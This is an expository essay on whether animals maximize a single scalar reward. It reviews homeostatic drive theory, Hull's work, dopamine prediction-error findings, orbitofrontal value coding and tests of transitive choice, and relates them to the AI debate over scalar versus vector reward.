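# Homeostatic and multi-drive models of animal motivation as evidence on scalar reward

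## Reward, drives and the claim at issue

An animal that is both hungry and thirsty can usually meet only one need at a time, and theories of motivation try to explain how it chooses. Some treat the animal as maximizing a single quantity, to which food and water both contribute. Others treat hunger, thirst, fear, cold, fatigue and the rest as separate drives that compete for control of behaviour and need not share a common measure. The disagreement began in psychology and biology, and it now extends to artificial intelligence because agents trained by reward are usually given one number to maximize.

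Aristotle wondered whether a person equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and drink at equal distances. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, and the puzzle became known as Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, put mice in this position. They deprived the mice of food and water and held each one's head still in front of two spouts, one for liquid food and one for water. An odour signalled that both were available, and the mouse's first lick determined which it got. Each session ran for hundreds of trials, until the mouse was sated.

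The mice chose the same thing many times running and then switched abruptly, with a chance of roughly 6 per cent of ending a bout on any given trial. This fitted none of the three simple strategies the experimenters had considered: satisfying one need completely before turning to the other, always serving the greater need and so alternating regularly once the two were level, or choosing at random. Relative need mattered, since thirstier mice chose water more often, but a mouse's last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. When the needs were about balanced, the mice repeated their last choice more than 90 per cent of the time.

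Long bouts of eating and drinking do not show whether such a mouse is maximizing one quantity. A mouse that maximized total relief from hunger and thirst, minus a small penalty for each switch between activities, and had a little noise in its decisions, would produce long bouts. So would a mouse with two drives that inhibited each other, if the dominant drive tended to stay dominant. To go further, one must say what the quantity is and whether it is supposed to exist in the animal's brain or only in the observer's description.

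### The vocabulary of reward

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that supplies most of the terms in this dispute, describes an agent acting in a sequence of time steps. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning everything about its situation that bears on what happens next, and it takes an action. It then finds itself in a new state and receives a reward, which is a number. The agent's aim is the largest return, the sum of all the rewards to come, and most versions of the theory discount the later ones:

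return at time t = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward received at time t, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away adds 0.81 to the return. The value of a state, written V, is the return the agent can expect from that state onward.

An agent does not start out knowing these values. It can learn them from its own mistakes, and the size of the mistake at each step is the reward prediction error. Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, give the standard form:

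δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

The first two terms, the reward just received and the discounted value of the next state, are together what the agent now has reason to expect. The last term is what it expected before. The agent then corrects its old estimate by adding a fraction α (the learning rate) of the error, so Vₜ becomes Vₜ + αδₜ.

Take a thirsty mouse that hears a tone at step 1 and gets a drop of water worth 1 at step 2, after which the trial is over. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let both values start at 0. On the first trial the error at the tone is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. The error at the water is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of step 2 to 0.5. On the second trial the error at the tone is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, before any water has arrived, and the error at the water has fallen to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With more trials the two values settle at 0.9 and 1, and both errors go to zero. If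 the experimenter now withholds the water, the error at step 2 is 0 − 1 = −1. (The tone itself still comes as a surprise, because nothing announces it. The moment just before it keeps a value near 0, so the tone's arrival produces an error of about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.)

Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave in much this way. Bech and colleagues report that these neurons fire at an unexpected reward, that with training they come to fire at the cue that predicts it, and that their firing drops below the resting rate when an expected reward fails to come. The match is imperfect, because in mice, unlike monkeys, some response to a fully predicted reward usually remains. Still, on this reading dopamine tracks the error in predicting reward rather than reward itself.

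Many researchers in the field also hold the reward hypothesis, a much more general view that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three dogmas.

### Where an animal's reward might come from

A programmer can feed a video game's points to an agent as reward, but a squirrel in a forest gets no such signal from its environment. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this problem the "reward paradox", because the taste of an apple is a sensation like any other and the animal has to work out for itself what the apple is worth.

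An old account of reward starts from homeostasis, the process that keeps temperature, water, glucose and other bodily variables within narrow bounds. Each variable has a set point, the value that regulation tends to restore, and the variables' current values make up the animal's internal state. A bodily need produces a drive, the motivation to meet that need. In formal models, drive is a function of the distance between the internal state and the set points, and homeostatic reinforcement learning defines reward as the reduction of that drive.

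On this account, water is worth a lot to a very thirsty animal and little to one that has just drunk. The water also stays in the animal's body and changes how much the next drink is worth, whereas points in a video game are gone once the agent has learned from them. Juechems and Summerfield observe that laboratory practice tends to hide this difference, because experimenters typically end the session when a monkey is no longer thirsty enough to work.

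A defender of the standard theory can reply that hunger and thirst are part of the state. The theory does not require the boundary between agent and environment to be the skin, so a reward can depend on the water in the blood as well as on the position of the food. Juechems and Summerfield allow that this might work for hunger, but they find it harder to defend for moods and moral attitudes, such as a committed vegetarian placing little value on a hamburger. The reply seems good for bodily needs, so the changing value of water is not, on its own, evidence against a single reward.

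A scalar reward is a single number received at each time step, and designers build a learning agent to maximize the long-run sum of these numbers. A vector reward consists of several numbers at each step, one for each objective, that are not added up in advance. For example, a drink might bring (0, 2), meaning no food and two units of water. Scalarization is any rule, linear or not, that turns several objectives into one number.

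The most common rule is a weighted sum, which has a well-known limit. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) cites this limit against the case for scalar reward. Suppose three patches of ground offer food and water in the amounts (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). An animal that needs some of each should go to the mixed patch, but no weighted sum ranks that patch first. With weights w and 1 − w, the mixed patch always scores 1.5, and the better of the other two always scores at least 2. Scoring each patch by its scarcer item does rank the mixed patch first, by 1.5 to 0. That rule also yields a single number, so the limit applies to weighted sums and not to scalarization in general. Strict priority is a harder case, in which any extra water, however little, outranks any amount of food, and food only breaks ties. No single number can then represent the animal's preferences,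 at least where the amounts vary continuously.

### Five claims that pass for one

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that all intelligence, natural and artificial, serves the maximization of a scalar reward. Vamplew and colleagues reply that animals pursue several objectives that no single reward can replace. This recent dispute matters to designers of artificial agents, who must decide whether to train an agent on one number or several. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent built to maximize one number is more likely to behave unsafely.

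Both parties appeal to animals, and "animals maximize one thing" can mean at least five different things.

The claim can be about evolution. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so it selects for one quantity, fitness. Neither party rejects this fitness claim. A heritable way of choosing that raises the number of offspring supports it, while a way of choosing that lasted for many generations even though rivals in the same population left more descendants would be evidence against it. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) reports a supporting case in which male flies ranked females from a set of genetically uniform lines in one consistent order, and their choices brought them more offspring.

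We cannot infer what happens inside an animal from selection for fitness alone. Silver and colleagues themselves suggest that an animal may learn during its life from an internal reward that promotes fitness but is distinct from it. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (2015) makes a related distinction between theories of how an animal decides and models of what selection has favoured. Critics often object that real organisms cannot do the calculations that optimization requires, which is a fair objection to the theories but not to the models.

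The choice claim is that an animal behaves as if it maximized one quantity, whatever its brain is doing. Economics supplies the tests. An animal that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and a stable preference for C over A would count against any single scale. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) explain in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that such tests can mislead, because an option's worth depends partly on the chooser's state, which an experiment can alter by accident. An animal trained on meagre rations may be hungrier than one trained on ample ones, so the two can choose differently without either being inconsistent.

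If a chooser maximizes an expected sum of reward, replacing a component shared by two gambles with the same new component should not change its preference between them. *Risky choice* (2022) reports thousands of such choices by three rhesus monkeys. Few preferences reversed, but their strength shifted substantially, and a model in which the monkeys distort probabilities fitted the data better than one in which they weigh payoffs by the true odds. This is evidence against the monkeys maximizing an expected sum of reward, but they may still assign each gamble a single number, as they do in the better-fitting model.

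The choice claim can also become trivial. Silver and colleagues grant that for any behaviour one can pick a reward whose maximization produces it, though they intend their own hypothesis to be much stronger. The choice claim therefore has content only if the observer specifies the quantity being maximized, and the internal states it depends on, before looking at the choices. The claim does not follow from the fitness claim either. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* (2025) argues that natural selection does not work by principles of coherence, and that a choice that breaks economists' rules may still raise the chooser's fitness.

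The reward claim is that the brain combines food, water, safety and other needs into one number and learns from it. Behaviour alone cannot establish this. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards molecules it needs by changing direction less often while their concentration is rising. An observer could fairly describe it as maximizing concentration, but it has no brain and probably does not learn. Better evidence would be a neural signal that puts food and water on the same scale, according to current need, and that changes learning about both when an experimenter alters it. Two signals, each driving learning about its own need only, would be evidence against the claim.

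*Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025) suggests a way to test whether the brain computes a single reward or a separate one for each need. Eleven mice learned that one tone meant food in one port and another tone meant water in a second port. The experimenters then restricted either food or water overnight and examined dopamine neurons' responses to each tone. Hunger selectively gated these responses. This helps show how needs affect the dopamine system, but it does not settle the question, because a brain that computed a single reward from its current internal state would also respond more to the food tone when hungry. A more telling test would replace an expected drop of water with a morsel of food that the animal values equally. A single reward would produce no prediction error, whereas separate rewards would produce two, a negative one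 for the missing water and a positive one for the unexpected food.

People often confuse the reward claim with the broadcast claim, that one teaching signal goes out to all the brain's learning circuits. In the simplest models, one reward does produce one error. Recordings that showed the same error, at the same event, in dopamine neurons serving different regions would support the broadcast claim, and different errors would count against it. But one claim can be true while the other is false. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024) shows this with a model in which each neuron has its own prediction and its own learning rates for positive and negative errors.

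Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance. A neuron that learns three times as fast from positive errors as from negative ones settles on a prediction of 7.5, and a neuron with the opposite bias settles on 2.5. A reward of 5 then produces an error of −2.5 in the optimistic neuron and +2.5 in the pessimistic one, so a single reward does not produce a single teaching signal. Conversely, Vamplew and colleagues argue that dopamine in real brains may carry prediction errors in many domains of life without a single objective behind them.

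The final claim, the common-scale claim, is that an animal compares unlike options on one scale at the moment of choice. Neuroscientists call such a scale a common currency. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (2019) provides evidence for it. Two macaques chose between bundles of the same two liquids in varying amounts. An indifference curve joins the bundles that an animal likes equally well, and signals in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, followed these curves. Strict priority of one need over another would be evidence against a common scale. The results from Richman and colleagues' mice are harder to interpret. If the mice simply compared hunger with thirst, their choices should follow the balance of needs from trial to trial, but their previous choice predicted the next one better. Vamplew and colleagues accept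 that the brain may hold something like a common currency, but add that its exchange rate with each need changes with the context.

Even a fixed exchange rate at the moment of choice would not show that the animal learns from one reward. A modular agent has a separate learner for each need, each with its own reward and prediction error, and combines their action values only when it has to choose. Suppose its food learner values the left spout at 3 and the right spout at 0, and its water learner values them at 0 and 2. The agent adds the values, gets 3 for left and 2 for right, and goes left. A monolithic agent, which has one learner trained on one combined reward, could arrive at the same totals and make the same choice.

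## 1920s to 1980s: drive reduction and the common currency of behaviour

The physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the term "homeostasis" in the 1920s. Textbooks usually explain it with a thermostat, which detects departures from a fixed temperature and corrects them, but *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (2024) traces that picture to the cyberneticists, later theorists of control systems, rather than to Cannon. Curt Richter showed that behaviour is also part of homeostasis. Geary (2013), in *Curt Richter and the behavioral control of homeostasis*, recounts the first example in Richter's 1943 review, in which an animal without adrenal glands loses salt in its urine, develops a strong appetite for salt, and replaces the loss by eating more salt.

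In the same year the psychologist Clark Hull published *Principles of Behavior*, which made bodily need the basis of learning. Hull defined a need as a shortage or excess of something the animal must have in the right amount to survive, such as food, water or warmth. Needs produce drive, and drive makes the animal act. If an action soon reduces the need, the link between that action and the stimuli present at the time grows stronger. A hungry rat that happens to press a lever and gets food is therefore more likely to press when it next sees the lever. Hull called this strengthening primary reinforcement, and in later terms the reward is the relief of the need.

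Hull wavered over what had to decrease for a response to be reinforced. Gondra (2006), in *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull*, compared *Principles of Behavior* with Hull's private notebooks and found several versions of the law of reinforcement. In some versions the need itself decreases, and in others the "drive stimulus" does, which is the local sensation that goes with a need, such as hunger pangs. The distinction matters because eating might stop a pang at once, but the need remains until the food is digested. By 1949, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, Hull had settled on the sensory version, a drop in the "receptor discharge characteristic of a need".

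### One drive for every need

Hull also held that all needs contribute to a single general drive. According to Gondra, the idea goes back to 1916, when Hull read in Cannon's book on the emotions that the main emotions all have the same effects on the internal organs, which suggested that one state of excitement might underlie them all. Hull returned to the idea in 1939 because of Carl Warden's experiments with the obstruction box, in which an animal must cross an electrified grid to reach what it wants. Hull took them to show that drive strengthens every response.

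Other findings supported the same view. Caffeine seemed to excite animals generally. Sexual behaviour persisted after castration and increased with hormone injections, and rats that had eaten their fill kept pressing a lever for food. Hunger alone doesn't easily explain this last result, but thirst and other drives could if they also help power the food habit. As a mechanism, Hull suggested that needs release substances into the blood, which carries them to the nervous structures underlying all the animal's habits.

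In the 1949 version, the tendency to make a response is a product:

tendency = D × V × K × J × H

D is drive and H is habit strength, which grows with the number of reinforcements towards a ceiling of 1. V is the intensity of the stimulus, K is the amount of food and J is its delay. Drive from lack of food rises for about 59 hours and then declines, because starvation weakens the animal. When two responses are incompatible, the animal makes the one with the stronger tendency at that moment.

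Suppose a rat has a habit of strength 0.6 for pressing a lever and one of 0.4 for turning a wheel, and set V, K and J to 1. A drive of 2 gives tendencies of 1.2 and 0.8, and a drive of 3 gives 1.8 and 1.2. More drive makes the rat more active, but its tendency to press the lever remains the stronger one, so general drive cannot explain why a rat looks for food when hungry and for water when thirsty. Hull explained this by the drive stimulus. A dry mouth is a stimulus, like a light or a tone, and the rat can learn to respond to it with habits that have brought water before.

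The theory predicts that adding thirst to hunger should, other things being equal, make a rat work harder for food. Hull himself postulated only that some drives partly activate habits learned under others. But adding a second drive often has the opposite effect. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* (Verplanck and Hayes, 1953) noted that animals without water eat less than usual and that hungry animals drink little. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin) cites many experiments in which strong thirst impaired learned responses for food, and hunger impaired responses for water.

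A defender of Hull could point out that thirst also changes the stimuli inside the rat, and that under Hull's postulates a habit weakens when the stimuli around it change. But the theory then has one term that raises responding and another that lowers it, so it can accommodate either result unless someone measures the two separately.

### Reward without relief, and relief without reward

Drive reduction faced a more direct challenge from saccharin, which tastes sweet but gives no nourishment. Animals drink more saccharin solution than water, and they will run a maze or press a bar to get it. In 1950 the psychologists Sheffield and Roby reported that saccharin rewarded hungry rats.

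Hungry animals kept responding for saccharin solution even though it gave them no nourishment. Hull's theory could explain why sweetness was rewarding at first, because a stimulus that regularly accompanies reinforcement becomes a reinforcer itself, and sweetness accompanies nourishing food from an animal's first milk. But an acquired reward of this kind should fade once the nourishment stops. The effect did not depend on the water in the solution either. In a later experiment, rats ran down a runway for dry pellets of saccharin and clay, and they showed no sign of giving up after 250 trials.

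Nourishment still seems to matter over the longer run. In *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) found that taste alone was enough to produce a preference and increase consumption. But it was a much weaker reinforcer than taste with nutrition and, unlike sucrose, it did not make the animals respond more and more over time.

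In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever for a brief electric current instead of food or drink. With the electrode in certain places, especially the septal area, the rats pressed again and again, although the current met no bodily need that anyone could identify. Rats would also trade the current against things that do meet needs. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, describes later work by Shizgal and Conover, whose rats chose between brain stimulation and rewards they could taste. The rats valued a combination of the two at roughly the sum of their separate values. Shizgal and Conover inferred that the brain represents both on a single dimension. The orderly choices make this a reasonable guess, but it is still a guess about the brain based on behaviour.

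Saccharin and brain stimulation reward an animal without relieving a need, and relieving a need can also fail to reward it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an earlier experiment in which thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water by mouth. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. Pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount through a tube straight into the stomach for the other.

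Both groups stopped pecking the green key. The animals that could drink switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then slowed down as they became sated. The animals with the tube never took up pecking the yellow key, although doing so would have relieved their thirst. In a further test, different groups received different proportions of their water by drinking and through the tube. How soon they stopped pecking depended only on the total amount of water. So water delivered to the stomach sated the animals but did not teach them to peck. Similarly, rats in another experiment quickly learned to run down an alley to drink milk, but not to have it delivered to the stomach.

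Delayed absorption does not save Hull's theory. Late reinforcement is weak, and water placed directly in the stomach takes time to reach the blood, but so does water that an animal drinks. If the delay is too long in one case, it is too long in the other, so the reinforcement must come from something that happens in the mouth. The sensory version of Hull's theory explains this better, because a wet mouth might reduce the sensation of thirst before the body has absorbed any water. It has more difficulty explaining the effects of brain stimulation, unless the current also reduces some sensation of need.

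These results are less damaging to the general claim of scalar reward than to Hull's theory, which was an early form of it. They count against his proposal that reward comes from the immediate relief of a need, but leave the general claim open. An animal might still turn sweetness, the feel of water in the mouth and an electric current into one number and learn from that. The later mathematical version of drive reduction treats taste as an estimate of the relief to come.

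### Competition for one set of muscles

Researchers who studied animal behaviour in the wild started instead from the fact that an animal cannot feed and flee at once. In 1975 David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued that incompatible behaviours must therefore compete, and that they do so in a "final common path", the last stage of control that all of them share. The phrase goes back to the physiologist Charles Sherrington.

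Many readers have taken the argument to show that animals need a common currency. In *Pleasure the common currency*, Cabanac (1992) cites McFarland and Sibly for the point that an animal must rank its priorities, and proposes that pleasure supplies the scale. Spurrett mentions an obvious difficulty, that mountaineers go to great lengths for something that hurts.

The argument itself is also incomplete, because a shared path means that one behaviour has to win but does not determine how. Spurrett's example is the giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*, which eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other sea slugs and their eggs. It does not eat its own eggs while laying them, because egg laying releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving. Egg laying therefore suppresses feeding without the slug having to work out that the eggs are worth more as offspring than as food.

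The argument is stronger when an animal's choice depends on how strong each need is. If slightly more thirst can make an animal switch from food to water, and slightly more hunger can make it switch back, something in the animal must compare the two needs. This gives some support to the common-scale claim for choices of this kind.

### Turning food and danger into offspring

Spurrett calls a scale a "proximal" currency if it is part of the process of choosing, and an "ultimate" currency if it only describes the pattern in the choices. The currency that John McNamara and Alasdair Houston proposed in 1986 is ultimate. They wanted to explain behaviour by its evolutionary advantage, which requires comparing different kinds of benefits and drawbacks. Behavioural ecologists had been most successful with narrow measures, such as the net rate at which a foraging animal gains energy. Such measures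 can't be used to work out how much energy would make up for a one per cent chance of meeting a hawk.

McNamara and Houston converted both into expected reproductive success, using dynamic programming. The modeller lists the states an animal can be in, the actions open to it and the chance that each action leads to each new state. The modeller also specifies what each state is worth at the end of the period. The calculation then works backwards from the end, one step at a time, finding the best action in each state.

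Small birds in winter are a favourite subject for such models. Each day a bird must gain fat equal to nearly a tenth of its lean body weight to survive the night. Finding that much food exposes it to predators, and the extra weight makes it slower to escape them.

Suppose such a bird needs two units of reserves at dusk to survive the night, and can expect four offspring in the spring if it survives. In each period of the afternoon, it can feed in a sheltered bush or an open field. The bush is safe, but the bird has only an even chance of finding one unit of food there. In the field, a predator kills it with probability 0.2; otherwise it gains one unit. The numbers below are expected offspring.

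| Periods left | Reserves | Bush | Field | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no difference |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.2 | field |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3.2 | bush |
| 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.56 | field |
| 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.2 | bush |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.2 | bush |

A bird with one unit of reserves and two periods left should stay in the bush for now. There it has an even chance of reaching two units, worth 4, and an even chance of staying at one unit with one period left. The latter is worth 3.2 (second row of the table), since the bird would then do best to risk the field. The average for the bush is 3.6, compared with 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 for going into the field now. A bird with no reserves should go into the field at once.

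The best choice changes with reserves and the time of day, but the currency stays the same. The exchange rate between reserves and offspring does change. With two periods left, a first unit of reserves is worth 1.04 offspring (3.6 − 2.56), a second is worth 0.4 and a third is worth nothing. An observer who saw only the choices might conclude that hunger and fear take turns controlling the bird's behaviour, which would be wrong about the model but perhaps right about the bird's brain. A bird could make all of these choices with a simple rule that doesn't refer to offspring, such as "use the field only if the units still needed are at least as many as the periods left".

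So the model makes the fitness claim explicit, but is no evidence for a common scale in the head. Even as an account of fitness, it needs checking against real animals. Spurrett cites good evidence that many birds lay close to the number of eggs that would maximize their lifetime reproductive success. There is little reason to think that rewarding or punishing a bird would change that number, so selection seems to have maximized something here without the animal learning from reward. A common currency would matter most in explaining how animals divide their efforts between feeding, mating and avoiding predators, or over a whole life, but Spurrett adds that behavioural ecologists have had much less success in explaining these choices.

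### Tests of consistent choice

The usual test of whether animals choose as if they had one scale is transitivity, meaning that an animal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An animal choosing at random between each pair of three options will pass three times in four, so passing is weaker evidence than it may seem. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, 40 female fish each chose between three males, two at a time. The preferences of 36 were transitive, compared with about 30 expected by chance.

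Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, gave six marmosets choices between every pair of five foods. When the monkeys were sated, about 16 per cent of the possible triples of foods formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choice. When they were hungry, the figure fell to about 5 per cent. Their liking for each food did not change detectably, but they picked their favourites more reliably, which suggests that many of the cycles came from noise around a stable ranking. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to treat every cycle as proof that no ranking exists.

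A few violations are harder to explain as noise. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes a set of three odours that reliably produces cyclic preferences in a nematode worm. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can produce such a cycle even if each member is consistent, because the members may have different rankings. The experimenters ruled that out and traced the effect to interactions within single sensory neurons.

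The same species chooses more consistently when the options are foods. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports choices that fit the maximization of a single utility, on a more demanding test that varies the amounts of food as well as the kinds. The paper argues that the simpler test cannot show whether an animal prefers more of a good thing to less, because choices between pairs of items involve no amounts. Together, the two results suggest that an animal may be consistent about one class of options and not about another.

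Other apparent violations may come from changes in the animal's internal state. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* examined this possibility in starlings using a related rule, that adding a poor third option (a decoy) should not change an animal's preference between the first two.

The starlings chose between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter one. Each bird trained with two decoys, at separate stages. Both decoys were worse than the main options, but one supplied more food over a session and so left the birds better fed. In a group of six whose intake the experimenters did not control, the birds tended to favour the larger, later reward more strongly when the decoy was the one that supplied less food. In a second group of six, the experimenters gave extra food to even out intake, and the difference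 disappeared. Extra food could also shift the preference when no decoy was present. When diet was held constant, the presence of a decoy made no significant difference to the birds' choices.

The groups were small, and the first group's stronger preference under the meagre decoy fell just short of statistical significance. But the design separates the effect of hunger from that of the decoy well, and the explanation may extend to earlier reports. Grey jays, for example, had seemed irrational because their past choices affected how much risk they would take for three raisins instead of one. The bolder jays had collected about 25 raisins beforehand and the more cautious ones about 62, so the bolder birds may have had more to gain. The starling experimenters do not claim that state explains every inconsistency.

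Later work with starlings supports that caution. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, the birds chose between two options with the same ten-second delay to food. About 70 per cent of the time, they chose the one that had ranked higher among the options they had learned it with. Hunger during the test cannot explain this, since the bird was equally hungry for both, though its condition during learning might have contributed. But Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2020), in *Choosing fast and simply*, found that the time a starling took to respond to an option presented alone predicted its later choices between options. That fits a bird that gives each option a value in advance and does not need to compare them when it chooses.

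These experiments offer fair but uneven support for the choice claim. They are weaker evidence on whether an animal has one scale for all its needs, because nearly all of them tested choices between food options, between odours or between mates. A starling could rank every feeding option perfectly and still have no fixed way of comparing a meal with a safe place to sleep.

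## 1990s to 2014: one dopamine signal, one scale of value

Consistent choices do not reveal how a brain produces them. From the 1990s onwards, neuroscientists recorded brain activity while animals learned and chose. They found dopamine neurons that seemed to carry a single prediction error, and neurons in the cortex that seemed to value different rewards on one scale. These findings are still the strongest neural evidence that animals maximize a single quantity, though the claim that animals learn from one reward is separate from the claim that they choose on one scale.

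### Dopamine and the error in prediction

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published the paper that tied dopamine to reinforcement learning. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* describes the recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys learning that a flash of light preceded a bit of apple or juice. As the monkeys learned, the neurons' burst of firing moved from the reward to the light, and their firing dipped if the reward did not follow.

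The prediction error formula gives the same pattern, as in the earlier example of the mouse, the tone and the water. The dip is hard to explain in any other simple way. Nothing happens outside the monkey at that moment, so a neuron that merely responded to pleasant events would have nothing to respond to. The formula was not devised to fit neurons, since computer scientists had already used it in 1992 to teach a program backgammon.

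In *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, Schultz (2010) reviewed what single dopamine neurons respond to in awake monkeys. More of them responded to reward than to physically striking stimuli, risk or punishment. Their responses reflected the size and probability of a reward, so a 50% chance of 0.4 ml of juice should produce about the same response as a certain 0.2 ml. The responses were also scaled to the standard deviation of the possible rewards, so an extra 0.1 ml changes the response more when rewards vary little than when they vary a lot. Even if the signal is a single number, the same number can therefore represent different amounts of reward in different settings.

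Some researchers now doubt that dopamine signals prediction errors at all. Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed in 2022 that dopamine marks an event as meaningful enough for the animal to look back for its cause. Their model predicts that the dopamine response to repeated, unexpected sugar should grow, as they found it did, while the classic model predicts that it should shrink. Joe Paton's group ran the same tests and concluded that prediction-error models can explain most of the data. Namboodiri told The Transmitter that this was a fair point, but objected that no single version of the model captures all the known results. Joshua Dudman and colleagues propose instead that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns. Most researchers in the field would still rather revise the prediction-error theory than drop it.

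A more basic limit of the classic recordings as evidence for a single reward is that the light predicted only one kind of reward, juice. The prediction error for total reward therefore equaled the prediction error for juice. A brain with one prediction error for food and another for water could have produced the same recordings.

### Sugar against electric current

An experimenter has to offer an animal at least two different rewards to find out whether it values them on one scale. Conover and Shizgal (1994), in *Competition and summation between rewarding effects of sucrose and lateral hypothalamic-stimulation*, gave rats a choice between sugar and electrical stimulation of the brain. *On the neural computation of utility* (Shizgal and Conover, 1996) explains the method. Touching one empty spout triggered a train of electric pulses through an electrode near the hypothalamus, and touching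 another triggered a squirt of sucrose solution through a tube into the mouth. The sucrose drained out of the stomach through another tube, so the rat did not fill up. The amount of sucrose stayed the same, while the number of pulses in a train changed from one two-minute trial to the next.

The published graphs show one rat that had gone 17 hours without food. It almost always took the sugar when the trains were short and the current when they were long, and it liked the two about equally at 43 pulses. When sugar was available, it gave up trains of 34 and 38 pulses, which it had worked for when there was no sugar. This means it was not simply choosing the current whenever it was strong enough to be worth having.

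The experimenters then paired the sucrose with a 43-pulse train and offered the pair against current alone. It took a train of 68 pulses to make the rat give up the pair, compared with 48 for sucrose alone, so the rat valued the pair more than the sucrose. This does not show that the rat added the two values exactly, because value may not grow in proportion to the number of pulses.

Further tests suggested that the brain handles sugar and salt separately before putting them on one scale. Rats depleted of sodium by a diuretic gave up current to get salt solution, but valued the current as much as before. Closing the stomach drain, which let sucrose build up in the gut, lowered the value of the sugar and again left the current's value about the same. Shizgal and Conover reason that if bodily needs acted after the brain had converted sugar and salt to a common value, a lack of salt would make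 sugar more attractive too, though they had not yet tested this. They conclude that the brain weights each taste by need before combining the results, and that the current acts on the later stage.

These experiments give good evidence of a common scale at the moment of choice. Their main weakness as evidence for a single reward is that they measure choices between rewards the rat already knew, so they do not show what signal taught the rat to touch the spouts.

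### What a juice is worth to a monkey

In an experiment published in 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad looked for a common scale of value in single neurons as monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives an example. A monkey offered one unit of grape juice or three of apple might take the grape half the time, which implies that it values grape three times as highly as apple.

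Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, summarize how three types of these neurons responded. Each "offer value" cell tracked the value of only one of the juices. "Chosen value" cells tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, so such a cell should fire equally for one unit of grape and three of apple. "Taste" cells registered only which juice the monkey had chosen. The responses did not depend on whether a juice was on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it.

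Later experiments extended the result to delay, effort and probability. In one, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the activity of orbitofrontal neurons tracked the value implied by that trade. Rodents may be an exception. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that in rodents some orbitofrontal cells encode the amount of food and others encode the delay before it arrives, with no sign that the region combines the two.

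An earlier recording by Tremblay and Schultz seems to conflict with the idea of a fixed scale. The neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reply that the neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. For example, a neuron that can fire up to 20 times a second might respond to an offer of 2 units with 10 spikes a second when offers run from 0 to 4, and with 4 spikes a second when they run from 0 to 10. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai add that neurons tracking apple juice did so in the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water.

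This is a reasonable answer for choices within one session. But if the range keeps changing, the rest of the brain can't infer value from a neuron's firing rate without information about the range. The recordings are therefore better evidence for a common scale across the options at hand than for a fixed value for each good.

There is also evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex helps cause choices. People with orbitofrontal damage made more intransitive choices between foods than healthy people. In monkeys, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation of the region disrupted the comparison of two juices without changing the value of either offer. Location within the region seems to matter. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai found that damage to the central part impaired choices based on value while damage to the medial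 part did not, and *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that inactivating the medial part had no effect on such choices either.

### Dopamine and the price of a cue

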